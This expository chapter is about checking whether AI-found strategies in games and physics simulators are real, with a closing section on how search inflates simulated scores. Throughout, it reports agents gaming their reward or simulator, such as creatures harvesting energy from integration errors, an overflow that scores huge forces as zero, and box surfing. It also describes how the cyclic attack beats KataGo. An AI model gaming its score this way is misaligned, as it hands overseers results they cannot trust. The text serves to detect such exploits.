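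In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) used AlphaDev to find short sorting programs. The main claim is practical, but the programs' correctness can still be checked exactly. If a program sorts three numbers only by comparing and moving them, passing 13 tests proves it correct. These cover the six possible orders of three different numbers and the seven arrangements in which at least two are equal.

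No such list of cases can establish that the program is faster, because its running time depends on the processor, what else the processor is doing, and the data. According to He (2023), the team integrated the new routines into the LLVM standard C++ library, which millions of developers use, so the routines run on many kinds of computer, including some that nobody timed. Readers of Google DeepMind's (2023) announcement of "a faster algorithm for sorting" should ask which processors the team timed it on and which algorithm it beat there.

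### Poker and the reduced game

The rules of poker are as exact as those of chess, but the full game can be too large for a computer to solve. As *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) describes, researchers usually design a smaller game that resembles the original, compute an equilibrium for it (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone), and presume that the resulting strategy will also be strong in the full game. The smaller game might group similar hands and make a player treat every hand in a group alike.

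A finer reduction, with more and smaller groups, does not always give a better strategy. In *Abstraction in Large Extensive Games*, Waugh acknowledges substantial evidence for the expected improvement but shows that it can fail to occur. This is true both for exploitability, which measures how a strategy does against the worst possible opponent, and for a measure of how many mistakes the strategy makes.

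A small invented game shows how this can happen. Suppose coarse grouping leaves the program only a cautious strategy, which breaks even against every reply. Finer grouping lets it tell two hands apart, which makes a bold strategy possible. The bold strategy wins one chip against the obvious reply and loses three against a clever one. If the reduced game leaves out the clever reply, the program chooses the bold strategy because it wins a chip there, but it loses three chips to a real opponent who finds the clever reply.

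The program is computing

$$\max_{\sigma \in A} \; \min_{\tau \in B} \; u(\sigma, \tau)$$

where $A$ is the set of strategies open to the program, $B$ the set open to its opponent in the reduced game, and $u$ the program's winnings. If $B$ contains everything a real opponent could do, adding strategies to $A$ can only raise the winnings the program can guarantee. If $B$ leaves something out, a larger $A$ gives the program more ways to take advantage of an opponent who doesn't exist.

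An agent can learn from a poker program in which every card and bet is correct and still end up with a strategy for a different game. An investigator should identify which game the program solved, then test the strategy in the full game against opponents who can make any legal move.

### KataGo and the missing opponents

Self-play has a similar weakness, even when nobody simplifies the game, because a program that trains against itself meets only the opponents it can produce. Self-play made KataGo, an open-source Go program, far stronger than human professionals, but that does not show that it is strong against every possible opponent.

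*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary, a program trained specifically to beat KataGo. It found what is now called the cyclic attack. The adversary gets KataGo to form a group of stones that closes into a loop, then surrounds and captures the group, and KataGo does not detect the danger in time. The attack could still succeed when KataGo searched with up to ten million visits (steps of lookahead) per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack and used it by hand to win convincingly against several superhuman programs.

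That last result rules out a fault in one version of KataGo as the whole explanation. It doesn't show that the attack is a strong way to play Go, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that humans can easily handle the positions it leads to. The adversary discovered something about programs like KataGo, and the investigator can test that claim by trying the attack on other programs.

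KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. A retrained adversary still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. In February 2024 the developers added positions from newer attacks, but another adversary beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even at 65,536 visits. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested three defences, and none withstood newly trained adversaries. But the win rates were lower than against the undefended program, so the extra training may have made attacks harder to find.

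Investigators can test the new strategy by training a fresh opponent solely to beat it. A long record against old opponents, or against an attack the strategy has already trained on, is a poor substitute. The same reservation applies to the chess concepts, because AlphaZero also learned from self-play. Its search chooses a plan by considering the replies AlphaZero predicts, but a different opponent might find a better reply.

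### Gran Turismo and real cars

Gran Turismo is a PlayStation racing game, and GT Sophy is an agent that Sony trained to drive in it. The Decoder reports that in 2021 Sophy beat four of the world's best players in time trials and in a head-to-head race. This is good evidence about the game, because the game's own code controlled how the cars behaved and the opponents were the experts Sophy was supposed to beat.

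That code leaves out racing's sportsmanship rules, and Inverse quotes the researchers as calling them important but under-specified. They designed the reward to make Sophy competitive while respecting these rules. But the reward is a formula, whereas human stewards judge a collision by looking at what happened. If Sophy invents a new way to overtake, the game can show that the move is fast, but a steward may still have to judge whether it is fair.

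The claim is much less certain if it is about real cars. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing Champion Gran Turismo Drivers with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, hold that games like Gran Turismo faithfully reproduce the non-linear control challenges of racing. For example, once the tyres start to slide, turning the wheel twice as far does not turn the car twice as sharply. A game could reproduce this general difficulty very well and still be wrong about how a real car would handle a particular corner.

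Suppose Sophy saves a fifth of a second by running over a kerb at a certain angle. Players of that version of the game can copy the trick at once, and it stays useful until an update changes the physics. For a racing team, the time saved is a reason to run a test. The team would first want to know how the game calculates the kerb's force on the tyre, because agents are good at finding errors in simulated contact. It would also want to know whether anyone has compared that calculation with measurements from a car, and what the kerb does to the suspension after fifty laps.

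### Virtual objects as real objects

A defender of simulation might object that the car in Gran Turismo is a thing in its own right, not just an imitation. Chalmers (2018) defends a view of this kind in *The Virtual and the Real*, arguing that virtual objects are real digital objects rather than fictions like the characters in a novel. Beisbart adds in a reply, *Virtual Realism* (2019), that if Chalmers is right about virtual reality, the same should hold for the objects in scientific simulations. The spring in the simulated hopping leg would then be a real digital object too.

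Chalmers's view gives some support to people who take discoveries in games seriously, because it implies that the agent that made Q\*bert's platforms blink found out something about objects that exist. But it does not follow that a digital spring behaves like a steel one. Even if both are real, they are different objects, and an engineer still has to measure how alike they are.

Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, discusses the virtual calculator, a case where the digital version and the ordinary one do coincide. Chalmers holds that a virtual calculator is a real calculator if it has the same organisation as an ordinary one, because then it really calculates. Juul objects that games and virtual reality always implement their source material selectively, even in the most detailed virtual car. In *The Virtual as the Digital*, Chalmers answers Juul and Beisbart by developing his account of digital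 objects and data structures.

Calculators and chess both have stipulated rules, so a program that gets the permitted chess moves right is playing chess, whatever the board is made of. Much of what a car does depends instead on the properties of rubber and asphalt, which someone has to measure. An engineer can therefore accept either Chalmers's view or the fictionalist one without changing any prediction about how a real car will take a corner.

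## Spotting strategies that depend on errors in simulated physics

Once an investigator has decided that a simulator stands for something physical, the next step is to check whether a surprising strategy depends on an error in it. This doesn't require a robot yet, because most of the evidence is in the saved policy and the original simulator. Errors in simulated physics tend to come from a few sources, and it helps to know how each one can lead to a high score.

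Many of the documented cases come from evolutionary search. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked researchers in that field for stories of surprising results and published the 32 most striking of 90 submissions. The accounts are first-hand, but because of this selection, the collection can't be used to estimate how often a search ends in an exploit.

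### Energy from the integration rule

Under explicit Euler, the energy of the hopping leg's undamped spring grew by the factor $1 + (\omega h)^2$ in each step. A time $T$ contains $T/h$ steps, so over that time the energy grows by

$$\left(1 + \omega^2 h^2\right)^{T/h} \approx e^{\omega^2 h T}$$

Take a spring with $\omega = 20$ radians per second, which swings back and forth about three times a second. In one simulated second, explicit Euler gives these results:

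| Time step | Growth per step | Steps | Energy after one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 4% | 100 | about 50 times the start |
| 0.005 s | 1% | 200 | about 7 times |
| 0.001 s | 0.04% | 1,000 | about 1.5 times |
| 0.0001 s | 0.0004% | 10,000 | about 1.04 times |

The exact answer is 1. Halving the time step halves the exponent, which reduces the growth factor to roughly its square root. A strategy whose payoff changes this much with the time step is suspect, because the step is a program setting that corresponds to nothing on the robot.

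The exponent also contains the square of the frequency. After one second, a spring with $\omega = 40$ and a step of 0.01 s has about 2.8 million times its original energy. A rule like this strongly favors small, rapid movements in a search.

Karl Sims ran into this problem in the early 1990s when he evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks, whose bodies and control networks evolved together. According to Lehman and colleagues, his simulator first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for ordinary motion. But some creatures evolved to swim gained free energy by quickly twitching small body parts, which sent them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The system he published in 1994 used a more accurate method that took shorter time steps when the estimated error grew. Sims also offers a video of outtakes in *Evolved Virtual Creatures* that shows some of these exploits.

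Many engines now use a semi-implicit rule, which updates the position with the new velocity instead of the old one. MuJoCo's manual calls this strictly better than explicit Euler. It is also the default in DART, another physics engine, according to DART's *Numerical Methods Primer*. For the same spring, with stretch $x$ and rate of change $v$, the semi-implicit rule keeps the following quantity exactly constant:

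$$v^2 + \omega^2 x^2 - h\omega^2 x v$$

The first two terms are proportional to the true energy. With $\omega = 20$ and $h = 0.01$, the third is never more than a tenth of their sum, so the energy oscillates by about 10% either way but does not drift. Once $h$ reaches $2/\omega$, here 0.1 s, the motion grows without bound. The documentation of Newton, an engine that offers a semi-implicit solver, warns that the step must be small enough for the system's stiffness and damping. ArtiSynth's *Mechanical Models II* lists the rule as unstable for stiff systems.

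A semi-implicit rule therefore avoids this drift, but a simulation can still gain energy in other ways. MuJoCo's manual warns that fast-spinning bodies with uneven mass can gain energy if the engine handles their gyroscopic forces explicitly. Users can also introduce the error themselves when they describe damping with a polynomial, because a bad choice of coefficients gives a "damper" that pushes a joint along instead of slowing it down. The compiler does not check for this.

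Some rules remove too much energy instead of adding it. In September 2026, MuJoCo's developers added an option that keeps stiff springs stable at long time steps but damps contacts more than the user specified. A strategy that depends on landing softly could benefit from this extra damping as much as a swimming creature benefits from energy the simulator wrongly adds.

### Overlapping bodies and missed collisions

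A physics engine often detects a collision only after the two bodies overlap. It then applies a force to push them apart. If that force returns more energy than the collision absorbed, an agent can propel itself with the extra energy it gains from hitting the ground.

Nick Cheney and colleagues saw this happen with soft robots made of small cells. To save computation, their simulator used a longer time step for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells, and the time step became so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground between steps without the simulator detecting the collision. The corrective force then pushed them back up, and the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor. Because the robot's size controlled the time step, the search had in effect found a way to make the simulator less accurate. The researchers raised the minimum size, increased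 the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator calculated the step.

Overlap between bodies is weak evidence of an exploit on its own. MuJoCo's soft contacts allow some overlap by design, and a rubber foot should sink in slightly and spring back. An investigator has to check whether the contact returns more energy to the foot than the foot put into it.

Contact errors can also have causes other than the time step. Sims's jumping creatures exploited a fault in the collision code that threw a creature into the air when two corners of its body touched in a certain way. In NERO, a video game with evolving robots, the robots learned to wiggle up vertical walls instead of walking around them, which Lehman and colleagues trace to a little-known bug in the game's engine.

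A physics engine sometimes misses a collision. A ball moving at 10 metres per second travels 10 centimetres in a time step of 0.01 seconds. If the engine checks for overlap only at the end of each step, the ball can be in front of a 5-centimetre wall at one check and behind it at the next. DART's developers call this tunnelling and list it among the likely effects of a long time step, along with noisy or sticky contacts.

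*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, also lists contacts that stick when they should slide and false impulses from numerical jitter among the errors a search can exploit. It notes that the time step, the collision shapes, the solver's tolerance and the softness of the constraints determine which of these errors a search can find. Changing one setting may therefore remove one exploit and allow another.

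These errors can also make good strategies fail in simulation. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) reports simulated tests of more than ten robot-control models in which the robot often put an object in the right place and the simulator then ejected it. The benchmark counted these cases as policy failures, so a low simulated score is not always a reason to drop a strategy.

### Motors that follow impossible commands

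Many policies send a target angle to a servo (a motor with its own position control) instead of setting the motor's force directly. If the simulated servo is too strong, too light or too quick, an agent can learn movements that no physical motor could make.

A motor that swings back and forth $f$ times a second, through an angle $A$ on either side of the centre, must reach a peak speed of $2\pi f A$, with $A$ in radians. A motor with a top speed of 5 radians per second can therefore swing about 35 degrees each way at 1.3 Hz, but less than 5 degrees each way at 10 Hz.

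The 5 radians per second come from a real motor, in a soft robotic fish built at ETH Zurich. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, trained policies for it in MuJoCo. One motor pulls on two tendons that bend the fish's tail. Their model of the water has no memory, so it contains no wake, and it calculates thrust from the tail's current speed alone:

$$v = A \cdot 2\pi f, \qquad F_{\text{thrust}} \propto v^2$$

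Here $A$ is the size of the stroke. A stroke ten times smaller and ten times faster gives the same $v$ and therefore the same thrust. Real fish swim by shedding vortices with large, visible strokes, and the model cannot represent how these differ from small, fast ones.

When a policy could command the angle of the fish's motor freely, it settled on a small, rapid flutter. Limiting the motor's speed did not help, because the policy made the strokes smaller and faster. Smoothing the commands worked better, but was less effective when the fish's gait reversed.

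The flutter had two weaknesses. The policy commanded a rapid oscillation that the motor did not reproduce, and most of the resulting movement was outside the range in which anyone had checked the water model. In the recordings used to fit that model, 92% of the power in the tail's velocity was below 4 Hz, compared with 44% for the free policy.

They therefore had a second policy set the size, frequency and offset of a smooth rhythm with an upper limit on frequency. In simulation this kept 97% of the power below 4 Hz. Without further training, the second policy steered the physical fish in an outdoor pool to within 5 centimetres of 11 of 22 fixed targets, and of 5 of 8 when they disturbed the fish along the way. They placed the targets by hand, so these counts are not a general success rate.

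The case against the flutter is weaker than it looks, because the physical evidence covers only the successful alternative. Maloney and colleagues write that "we never ran an unconstrained policy on the fish." They expected the flutter to fail but describe it as a gait they cannot assess. Their comparison of the policies is also not controlled, since the policies trained with different versions of the water and motor models.

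A wrong motor model did not ruin every policy either. The policy that swam in the pool had also trained with an idealised servo, which had no delay and responded far more stiffly than the real one. The researchers measured the real motor only afterwards and found a delay of about 14 milliseconds. Slow, rhythmic strokes could tolerate that error. This is what Jakobi meant by a controller that is robust to inaccuracies in the base set.

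### Number overflow and missing physics

Computers store many numbers in a fixed amount of space. If a result is too large to fit, some programs wrap it around to a small number, as an old car's odometer returns to zero after its highest reading.

In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design software for braking aircraft on a carrier's deck. An incoming plane hooks a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A good solution stops the plane quickly without putting too much force on the plane or the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but evolution almost immediately produced nearly perfect landings, even for heavy bombers. The same settings would have been disastrous on a real carrier because they applied enormous force. In the simulator, that force sometimes overflowed the calculation and was recorded as zero, which earned a perfect score.

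Feldt became suspicious because the result had come too easily. He could find no fault in the evolutionary program, so he examined the physics simulator. The episode led to early work on using evolution to find bugs in software.

Strategies can benefit just as much from physics that the programmer left out, even if every calculation is correct. The hopping leg without damping and the fish's water without a wake are examples. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to find a hollow cage like a buckyball. The program put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists' energy model had passed careful checks, but evidently nobody had tested it on atoms that overlapped. Neural networks used as simulators can have similar gaps. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes networks that were trained on recordings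 without any falls and then almost never predicted one.

A simulator's omissions can also hide strategies that would work. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a physical, reconfigurable chip to tell two signals apart. The circuit performed worse when he disabled parts of the chip that were not connected to it, apparently because it used a subtle electromagnetic coupling with them. A search in a simulator that ignored disconnected parts could not have found that solution. But the circuit also relied on the temperature of the laboratory and the quirks of that one chip, so solutions found on real hardware can also depend on accidental conditions.

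### Faulty physics or a faulty score

Some absurd strategies involve no error in the physics. When Sims first rewarded creatures for their average speed over the ground, he got tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further. A real tower would also fall over, so the fault was in the score, which rewarded falling as well as walking. Sims corrected this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

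Peter Krcah had the same trouble when evolving creatures to jump. He first measured the greatest height reached by a creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures scored well by being tall and standing still. He then measured how high above the ground the creature's initially lowest block rose. Evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole. Instead of jumping, it tipped over and swung its foot into the air, scoring almost ten times as high as earlier jumpers.

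To tell the two faults apart, an investigator can ask whether the strategy would still score well if the simulated physics were perfect. A falling tower would still score well, but a creature that twitches to gain free energy from a physics error would not. A strategy that merely satisfies a bad score may transfer to a real machine. For example, a robot that learned to fall over in simulation may also fall over in reality, crossing the reality gap with a behavior nobody wanted.

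The carbon example is harder to classify. Lehman and colleagues put it among the badly chosen scores, because the energy model was the score. But that model was also supposed to describe how carbon behaves, and it gave the wrong energy for atoms in the same place. For someone using the result to learn about carbon, the example belongs with the errors in the physics.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a case that falls between a faulty scoring rule and a faulty physics engine. The researchers, at OpenAI, trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. Hiders earned a point when they all stayed out of sight and lost one when a seeker saw any of them, and seekers received the opposite. The agents got no reward for using the boxes and ramps around them.

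After about 25 million games, the hiders began building shelters from boxes. About 75 million games later, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and after another 10 million, the hiders had learned to move the ramps far away and lock them in place. The researchers expected no further strategies. But after 380 million games in total, seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then rode the box to the shelter, a trick known as box surfing. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes first.

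Box surfing works because of how the researchers defined movement. An agent can apply a force to itself whether or not it is touching the ground, and if it holds on to the box beneath it, the box moves too. A person standing on a crate cannot do this, because pushing themselves forward pushes the crate backward. MuJoCo solved the equations it was given, but they included a force with no opposite reaction. The score was also accurate, since the seekers did see the hiders.

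Box surfing is a legitimate discovery within the game, and Baker and colleagues count it as one of six stages of strategy. They also rightly list it among the agents' exploits of small inaccuracies in the environment's design, along with hiders running out of the play area behind a shield of boxes and agents using inaccuracies in the physics itself. OpenAI says in its post about the project that agents quite often find such unintended uses of an environment or physics engine. Box surfing is much weaker evidence than the shelters and ramps for how physical agents might use tools.

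### Five checks

An investigator can run five checks on a saved policy, starting with those that need the least judgement. It is worth first confirming that the policy gives the same result when rerun with the same settings. Otherwise, a change in the score may be unrelated to the change being tested.

**Energy audit.** The investigator adds up the energy at every step and looks for any that has no source:

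$$R = \Delta E - W + D$$

Here $\Delta E$ is the change in stored energy (motion, height and compressed springs), $W$ the work done by the motors, and $D$ the energy lost to friction and damping. Apart from small numerical errors, $R$ should be zero. Suppose a 5-kilogram leg rises 0.4 metres after take-off, which takes about 20 joules. If the last landing stored 8 joules in the spring and the motor added 5, at least 7 joules have no physical source. Checking each step as well as the total is best, because a gain at one step can cancel a loss at another.

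The audit would probably expose Sims's swimmers and Cheney's vibrating robots. It would miss the hopping leg without damping, because the mistake is in the equations, which conserve energy perfectly. It would also miss box surfing if the investigator counted the agents' movement force as ordinary motor work. In that case, it would be better to check what the agent pushes against.

An investigator can rerun the policy with half the simulation time step, then a quarter or a tenth, and check whether its score converges. The policy should still choose actions at the same rate, for example 50 times a second, while the engine calculates more steps between them. If the policy also acts more often, the test changes the controller as well as the physics. Because contacts amplify tiny differences, two runs may soon diverge even when nothing is wrong, so it makes more sense to compare average scores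 over many starting positions than single paths.

If a payoff collapses when the time step is shortened, that is good evidence of a numerical exploit, but not proof. Some engines tie the softness of a contact to the time step, so a shorter step may also change the modelled material. A stable payoff is even less conclusive, because shorter steps don't fix programming errors, like the one in Sims's collision code, or add missing physics. *Physical AI* makes a similar point about soft objects. A method can keep them from passing through each other without providing the stiffness or friction of a particular sponge, which someone has to measure.

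**Actuator limits.** Next, the investigator compares the motor commands with the real motor's speed, force and delay. To reject a rapid oscillation, calculating its peak speed is often enough. The investigator can also plot the commanded angle against the angle the motor actually reaches, ideally using a motor model fitted to measurements. In the fish study, such a model had an average error of about 1 degree against the recorded motion, compared with 3.6 degrees for the idealised model.

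A policy that stays within its motors' limits can still exploit errors elsewhere in the simulator. The fish's policy could respect a speed limit and still flutter its tail at frequencies where the water model was unreliable, so Maloney and colleagues looked at the frequencies of the tail's movement as well as the commands. A policy can also respect every motor limit and get its advantage from an error in how the simulator models contact.

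*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* explains that a video can miss a contact error because the faulty contact may last for a single physics step, between two frames. The viewer sees a can fly off but not what launched it. The paper's tool, SimuGuard, records every physics step and flags any object that, on contact, starts moving faster than the robot's touch or gravity can explain. It then replays the episode exactly and reruns it with one simulation setting changed, which helps show whether the fault decided the outcome.

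An investigator without such a tool can log the depth of each overlap, the force and its duration, and look for extreme values. The log would also reveal an overflow like Feldt's, if a force rises to an enormous value and then suddenly drops to zero. But a collision that the engine failed to detect leaves no contact to record, so the investigator must also look for bodies that have ended up on the other side of a wall. Wrong friction is even harder to spot, because the forces may all look reasonable.

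A strategy's odd appearance is only weak evidence that it depends on a physics error. Antoine Cully and colleagues searched for the fastest gait of a simulated six-legged robot for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed that walking with no foot touching the ground was impossible, but the search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues treat this as a valid solution, and it does not require any error in the simulated physics.

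An investigator can test for an exploit by rerunning the policy with small random changes to its starting position, sensor readings and motor commands. An exploit that needs two corners to meet at a precise angle will probably lose most of its score. The score may also fall because the search had selected a lucky run, which is a statistical problem rather than an error in the simulated physics.

Some sound strategies are delicate, however. A robot may fail to catch a thrown ball if its timing is slightly off, although the physics is right. Some exploits are also very robust, because an agent can rely on a flaw that is present in every game no matter how much else varies. Box surfing appeared in the hide-and-seek games even though the rooms, walls and numbers of objects were random. When Baker and colleagues reduced this randomness, the agents went through fewer stages of strategy.

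If a check finds an error, the investigator should correct it, run the search again and repeat all five checks on the new results. After Sims fixed his simulator, his creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. Punch's collaborators changed their model so that carbon atoms could no longer occupy the same point, but the next search found a low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law. The physicists then gave up on the project.

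## Estimating how much search inflates a simulated score

A controller can pass all five checks and still do worse on the robot than in the simulator, just because a search picked it for its high score. Every simulator scores some controllers too high and others too low. When a search compares thousands of them and keeps the top scorer, that controller is probably good, but its score is probably also too high. This happens even if the simulator has no major bugs and its errors average zero over all the controllers.

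Some of the inflation comes from luck in the simulated runs. An investigator can remove that part by rerunning the winning controller from new random starting positions and counting only the new scores. Rerunning doesn't remove the rest, because the simulator makes the same error about the same controller every time.

### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a paper about business decisions, named this effect. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces its simplest example, in which an analyst estimates the values of three options that are in fact worth the same. The errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. On average, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations with three options and by 1.54 with ten.

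The average excess can't be negative. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its excess is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero because nobody picked that option for its estimate.

The average excess is largest when the options have equal true values. It falls to 0.54 if the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. Smith and Winkler (2007) gave this figure in their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* to replace 0.22, which came from an error in their simulation.

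Errors that all the controllers share don't add to the inflation caused by search. If a simulator overstates every gait by 100 mm, all the scores are wrong but the ranking is right, so choosing the top one adds no further error. The inflation depends on how much the error varies from one controller to the next.

### The best of a thousand controllers

Suppose a search tries 1,000 controllers for a walking robot. On the real machine they would cover distances with a mean of 500 mm and a standard deviation of 100 mm. For each controller, the simulator adds an independent normal error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 mm. The simulated distances then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100^2 + 100^2} \approx 141$ mm. The highest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's simulated distance is about

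$$500 + 3.24 \times 141 \approx 958 \text{ mm}$$

Only part of that lead is real. With $R$ for the real distance, $S$ for the simulated one, $\mu$ for the mean, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_e$ for the standard deviations of real distance and error,

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid S] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,(S - \mu)$$

Here the fraction is one half, so the expected real distance is about 729 mm and the simulator overstates it by 229 mm. If the simulator is less accurate and its error has a standard deviation of 200 mm, the fraction drops to one fifth. The winner then scores higher in simulation, at about 1,225 mm, but its expected real distance falls to about 645 mm.

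The size of the search matters as well. With the error back at 100 mm:

| Controllers tried | Winner in simulation | Winner on the robot | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 718 mm | 609 mm | 109 mm |
| 100 | 855 mm | 677 mm | 177 mm |
| 1,000 | 958 mm | 729 mm | 229 mm |
| 10,000 | 1,045 mm | 772 mm | 272 mm |

Searching longer still helps, but in this example every extra millimetre on the robot comes with an extra millimetre of error.

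Smith and Winkler recommend a correction of this kind, which pulls an estimate back towards what one expected beforehand. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probability distributions. For a robot, engineers might estimate them from older controllers they have run both in the simulator and on the machine. Even then the correction is rough, because training adjusts one policy through many small steps instead of drawing independent controllers, so it is unclear how many candidates to count.

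Exploits inflate the winning score more than the formula above predicts, because they are extreme errors, which are very rare in a normal distribution. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 controllers exploit a flaw that adds another 1,000 mm to their simulated distance. One of the ten will almost certainly win, scoring about 1,718 mm. Because it is effectively the best of only ten controllers, it should cover about 609 mm on the robot, while the formula would predict 1,109 mm. Even 609 mm is optimistic, since it assumes that the gait works normally without the flaw.

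Longer searches are also more likely to find a rare exploit. If one controller in 10,000 uses an exploit, a search of 1,000 controllers will include such a controller about a tenth of the time, and a search of 100,000 almost always will.

### Simulation optimisation bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define a closely related quantity for policies trained on several versions of a simulator. Each version has its own parameters $\xi$, such as masses, friction and delays, drawn from a probability distribution. A policy with parameters $\theta$ has the expected score $J(\theta, \xi)$ in that version. The engineer can train on only $n$ versions, so training maximises the average over those, $\hat{J}_n(\theta)$. The simulation optimisation bias is

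$$b = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\theta} \hat{J}_n(\theta)\right] - \max_{\theta} \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J(\theta, \xi)\right] \ge 0$$

The first term is the winning score on $n$ sampled versions, averaged over all the samples the engineer might have drawn. The second is the best score any single policy could achieve across the whole distribution. The bias cannot be negative, because the policy that is best overall is also a candidate on every sample, so the winner on each sample scores at least as high. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) calls this kind of bias the optimiser's curse.

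Smith and Winkler compare the winner's estimate with the winner's own true value, while the simulation optimisation bias compares it with the true value of the best policy available. In the example of 1,000 controllers, the best one on the real robot would cover about 824 mm. The winner's simulated score is 134 mm above that, which corresponds to the simulation optimisation bias. Its real distance is 95 mm below, a shortfall that Muratore and colleagues call the optimality gap. The two add up to the 229 mm by which the winner's simulated score exceeds its real distance.

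In their example, a person in a catapult is about to be shot straight up and wants to fly as low as possible, but doesn't know whether the planet is Mars or Venus. The person can adjust only the spring. A setting optimised on 30 random draws of the planet suits whatever mix of Mars and Venus those draws happened to contain. The bias in this case was about 0.9 metres of height, and it shrank as the number of draws grew.

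Nobody can compute the bias exactly for a real training problem, so Muratore and colleagues estimate the optimality gap and use it to decide when to stop training. They train a candidate policy on some versions of the simulator. Then they train several reference policies on fresh versions and measure how far each reference beats the candidate on the reference's own versions. A large lead suggests the candidate fits its own versions too closely. They repeat the process with more versions until an upper confidence bound on the average lead falls below a chosen limit.

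This procedure can be run without a robot. It estimates how much a policy's score would drop in another simulator drawn from the same distribution. Because it uses no measurements from a robot, it cannot reveal an error that every version of the simulator shares, such as the hopping leg's missing damping.

### A quadruped's best gaits

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, measured how much scores fell between a simulator and a real four-legged robot with eight motors. Each motor swung smoothly back and forth, and two numbers controlled the whole gait. The score was the distance covered in ten seconds. Over ten evolutionary runs, the gaits that scored best in simulation averaged 1,294 mm in the simulator and 411 mm on the robot.

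The winners' distances varied little in simulation (standard deviation 55 mm) but widely on the robot (425 mm), so the simulated score was of little use for telling which winners would do well on the robot.

Mouret and colleagues had only two numbers to vary, so they could map the possible gaits, using 5,500 trials on the robot and 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one apparently had only one. Gaits in one corner of the map scored very well in simulation and very badly on the robot. But many others covered more than 900 mm in both, which is comparable to gaits tuned by hand.

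Neighbouring gaits therefore shared errors in this simulator, whereas errors in the normal model are independent from one controller to the next. A search that climbed the wrong peak found a whole region of overrated gaits. Mouret and colleagues attribute the errors mostly to slipping feet, which the contact model handled poorly, and to unstable gaits, which magnify small inaccuracies.

Their remedy, the transferability approach, is to learn where the simulator can be trusted. It works as follows:

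1. Run a few controllers on the robot and record how far the path of the robot's centre differs from the simulated path.
2. Describe each controller by its simulated behaviour. They used the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre and its final heading.
3. Predict how well an untested controller will transfer by averaging the results of the tested ones, giving more weight to those that behave similarly.
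4. Evolve controllers for two goals at once, a high simulated score and a high predicted transferability.
5. Every 20 generations, run the most unusual controller in the population on the robot and update the predictions.
6. At the end, choose the highest simulated score among controllers whose predicted transferability is above a set limit.

This took only about ten robot trials. The resulting gaits covered similar distances in simulation and reality. On the robot, they beat every alternative, including gaits evolved directly on the robot in 20 trials and gaits fine-tuned for ten steps after an ordinary transfer. They still fell well short of the best possible gait, which covered about 1,500 mm.

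Mouret and colleagues argue that it is easier to predict whether a gait will transfer from simulation to a real robot than to predict how far the robot will walk with it. Predicting distance would require learning the physics of a walking robot from a handful of trials, whereas a simple rule may be enough to spot a bad transfer. For example, the rule could be that a robot that leaps implausibly high in simulation will not do so in reality.

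The method could miss discoveries because it steers the search away from behaviour that the simulator models badly, some of which might work in reality. A low predicted transferability means that the simulated score is poor evidence, but it doesn't show that the strategy would fail.

### How well simulated scores rank real ones

Researchers often summarise a simulator's usefulness by the correlation between simulated and real scores. In the normal model this number has a direct meaning. If $\rho$ is the correlation and $k$ is the winner's lead in standard deviations (3.24 for 1,000 controllers), then

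$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{winner}}] = \mu + \rho\,\sigma_R\,k$$

Searching with a perfect simulator would gain 324 mm over the average controller. An error of 100 mm lowers the correlation to 0.71, which leaves 71% of that gain, and at a correlation of 0.18 only 18% remains.

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of 0.18 between indoor navigation agents' success rates in simulation and on a real robot. They trained nine agents in Habitat, a simulator of building interiors, and had them drive a small wheeled robot around cardboard obstacles in a laboratory. They then scanned the room in 3D and ran the same routes in simulation, for 810 runs in all. Nearly all the agents reached almost every goal in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. For a score that also rewards short paths, the correlation was 0.60, and 9 of the 36 pairs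 of agents changed order between simulation and reality.

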